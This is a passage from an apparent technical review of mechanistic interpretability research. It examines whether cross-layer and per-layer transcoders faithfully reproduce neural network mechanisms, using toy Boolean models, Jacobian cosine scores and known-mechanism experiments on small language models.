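e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

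The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 JumpReLU units per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer units ever activated. Instead, eight first-layer units computed all the outputs as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the results for both layers directly. An ordinary transcoder for each layer was equally accurate and kept the second step, with second-layer units that read only e, f, g and h.

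The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. If training limits only the number of active units, an active unit can write to another layer without counting again toward the limit. The JumpReLU version penalises the length of the unit's concatenated output vectors, so one unit that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers has a penalty of √N, while N separate units, one per layer, would have a total penalty of N. The researchers suggested penalising each layer separately. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active units were distributed over the layers.

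Another reader proposed a stronger test using an input that isn't Boolean. This reader would find the toy model more convincing if the cross-layer transcoder then gave a very different output from the network while the per-layer transcoders did not, because they thought faithfulness matters only when it affects predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers agreed that a faithful substitute should behave similarly on other data, but replied that faithfulness means more than this. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input.

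Simple algebra supports the reply. A shortcut can be built by hand from four first-layer units, ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. When all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, the units sum to i throughout that range, so the shortcut also has the right slopes from the inputs to i. The proposed test would catch it only outside that range. For example, at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The trained transcoder used JumpReLU units, so it might have failed sooner.

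An intervention between the layers distinguishes the shortcut from the network. When both pairs differ, setting the active neuron of the first pair to zero lowers i from 1 to 0 in the network but leaves it at 1 in the shortcut. The slope from e to i is 1 in the network and 0 in the shortcut. A comparison of Jacobians therefore has to cover each layer separately, because slopes from the first input to the last output can agree even when the intermediate steps differ.

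Evidence that language models have the same problem is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the two types of transcoder also led to different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" in the MIT licence and shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation. The steering result supports the per-layer explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit and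 that the cross-layer explanation could be correct.

### Scoring substitutes by their slopes

One can also use Jacobians to score a substitute without knowing the true mechanism. The usual score flattens each Jacobian, a table of slopes, into a vector and takes the cosine similarity between the layer's vector and the substitute's. In the invented example at (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71 even though half of the slopes are wrong. The score also ignores scale, so a substitute whose slopes were all half their true size would still score 1.

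*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare transcoders with an alternative design from Anthropic, in which each component is a matrix with a gate. When the gate opens, the component multiplies the layer's input by the matrix and adds the result to the output. On an 18-layer model, these mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian cosines than transcoders with the same number of active components. Larger transcoders also appeared to score lower, which fits the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, where larger dictionaries responded less accurately.

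Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to rank. Every active transcoder unit reads one direction and writes one direction, so with 47 active units the Jacobian can respond to at most 47 independent directions of input. The best cosine any such table can reach is

√(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / √(sum of all σ²)

where the σ are the singular values of the layer's Jacobian in descending order and k is the number of active units. If all 2,560 singular values of a layer were equal, 47 units could reach only 0.14. Real singular values are uneven, so the limit is higher. The components in the mixtures have ranks from 32 to 512, which largely removes it.

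The mixtures are more accurate but harder to read, because a matrix has no fixed output direction that a researcher could label. Some of the transforms also seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues present the work as an incomplete, preliminary update.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how closely the Jacobians of public transcoders match those of the original MLP layers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians is about 0.3. Nearly all of this comes from units that each closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP, both in what they read and in what they write. These units alone also score about 0.3, while all the other units together score about 0.05.

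Rank can't fully explain the low score. The researchers also tested the original layer with only its most active neurons kept, as many as the transcoder had active units. These neurons have the same limit on rank, but in late layers they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. The comparison favours neurons because their slopes are part of the Jacobian used as the standard, but it still shows that a sparse substitute could match the slopes better than these transcoders do.

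The units that don't resemble neurons show other signs of being arbitrary. At least in TopK transcoders, most don't recur when training starts from a different random seed, and many stay close to their random starting directions. They still improve the reconstruction of the layer's output, and some respond to specific phrases that no single neuron isolates. So a feature can label an input well without being part of the layer's mechanism.

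The researchers tested only slopes, not interventions. Their score weights every input direction equally, including many that rarely occur in text, and a cosine of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of a transcoder's predictions are wrong. The score also isn't comparable with the higher cosine from Ameisen and colleagues' tests, which used particular perturbations on a different model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) evaluates transcoders in three ways that need no derivatives: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all of them while each transcoder reads the original model's activations, and replacing all of them while errors pass from layer to layer. Perfectly faithful transcoders would give similar results each time. But similar results wouldn't prove faithfulness. The Boolean transcoder reproduces every activation exactly on its 16 inputs, so there would be no errors to accumulate.

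### Known mechanisms with real text

The toy models are far simpler than a language model. A lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but could be impossible with as many as a real layer has, according to the paper on the Boolean model. Two experiments come closer to a language model by using real text, while keeping the true units known.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons, of which only the eight most active can contribute on any token. Each layer is therefore a TopK transcoder, and a transcoder with the same width and sparsity could copy it exactly. The transcoder they trained had a normalised output error of only 0.01. However, the average cosine between each neuron's output vector and the most similar one in the transcoder was 0.709, compared with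 0.465 for an SAE trained on the layer's output and about 0.24 expected for random vectors. The transcoder evidently found much of the mechanism, but a good deal less than its 1% error would suggest.

In a similar experiment, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained a new gated MLP to imitate the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B on web text, using the same architecture. At full width, the new MLP left 2.3% of the output variance unexplained, and 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. At a quarter of the width, only 6.3% of the original neurons had a close match.

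In the quarter-width copy, no neuron closely matched the original's neuron 4300, which responds to opening brackets in asides. Instead, several neurons together produced the right output on the same tokens, with the largest contribution coming from one that responds to em dashes. This works on ordinary text because em dashes and brackets tend to appear in similar places. However, intervening on a feature for em dashes could change the copy's output in a way that it would not change the original layer's output.

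Neither experiment measured slopes, tested interventions or tried Jacobian matching, which Olah tested only on the absolute-value model. Jacobian matching could raise the scores of real transcoders by improving their mechanism, or by adding barely active units that correct the slopes only at the data points. The Jacobian cosine would rise in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would also have to test the transcoders with changes large enough to switch those units off.
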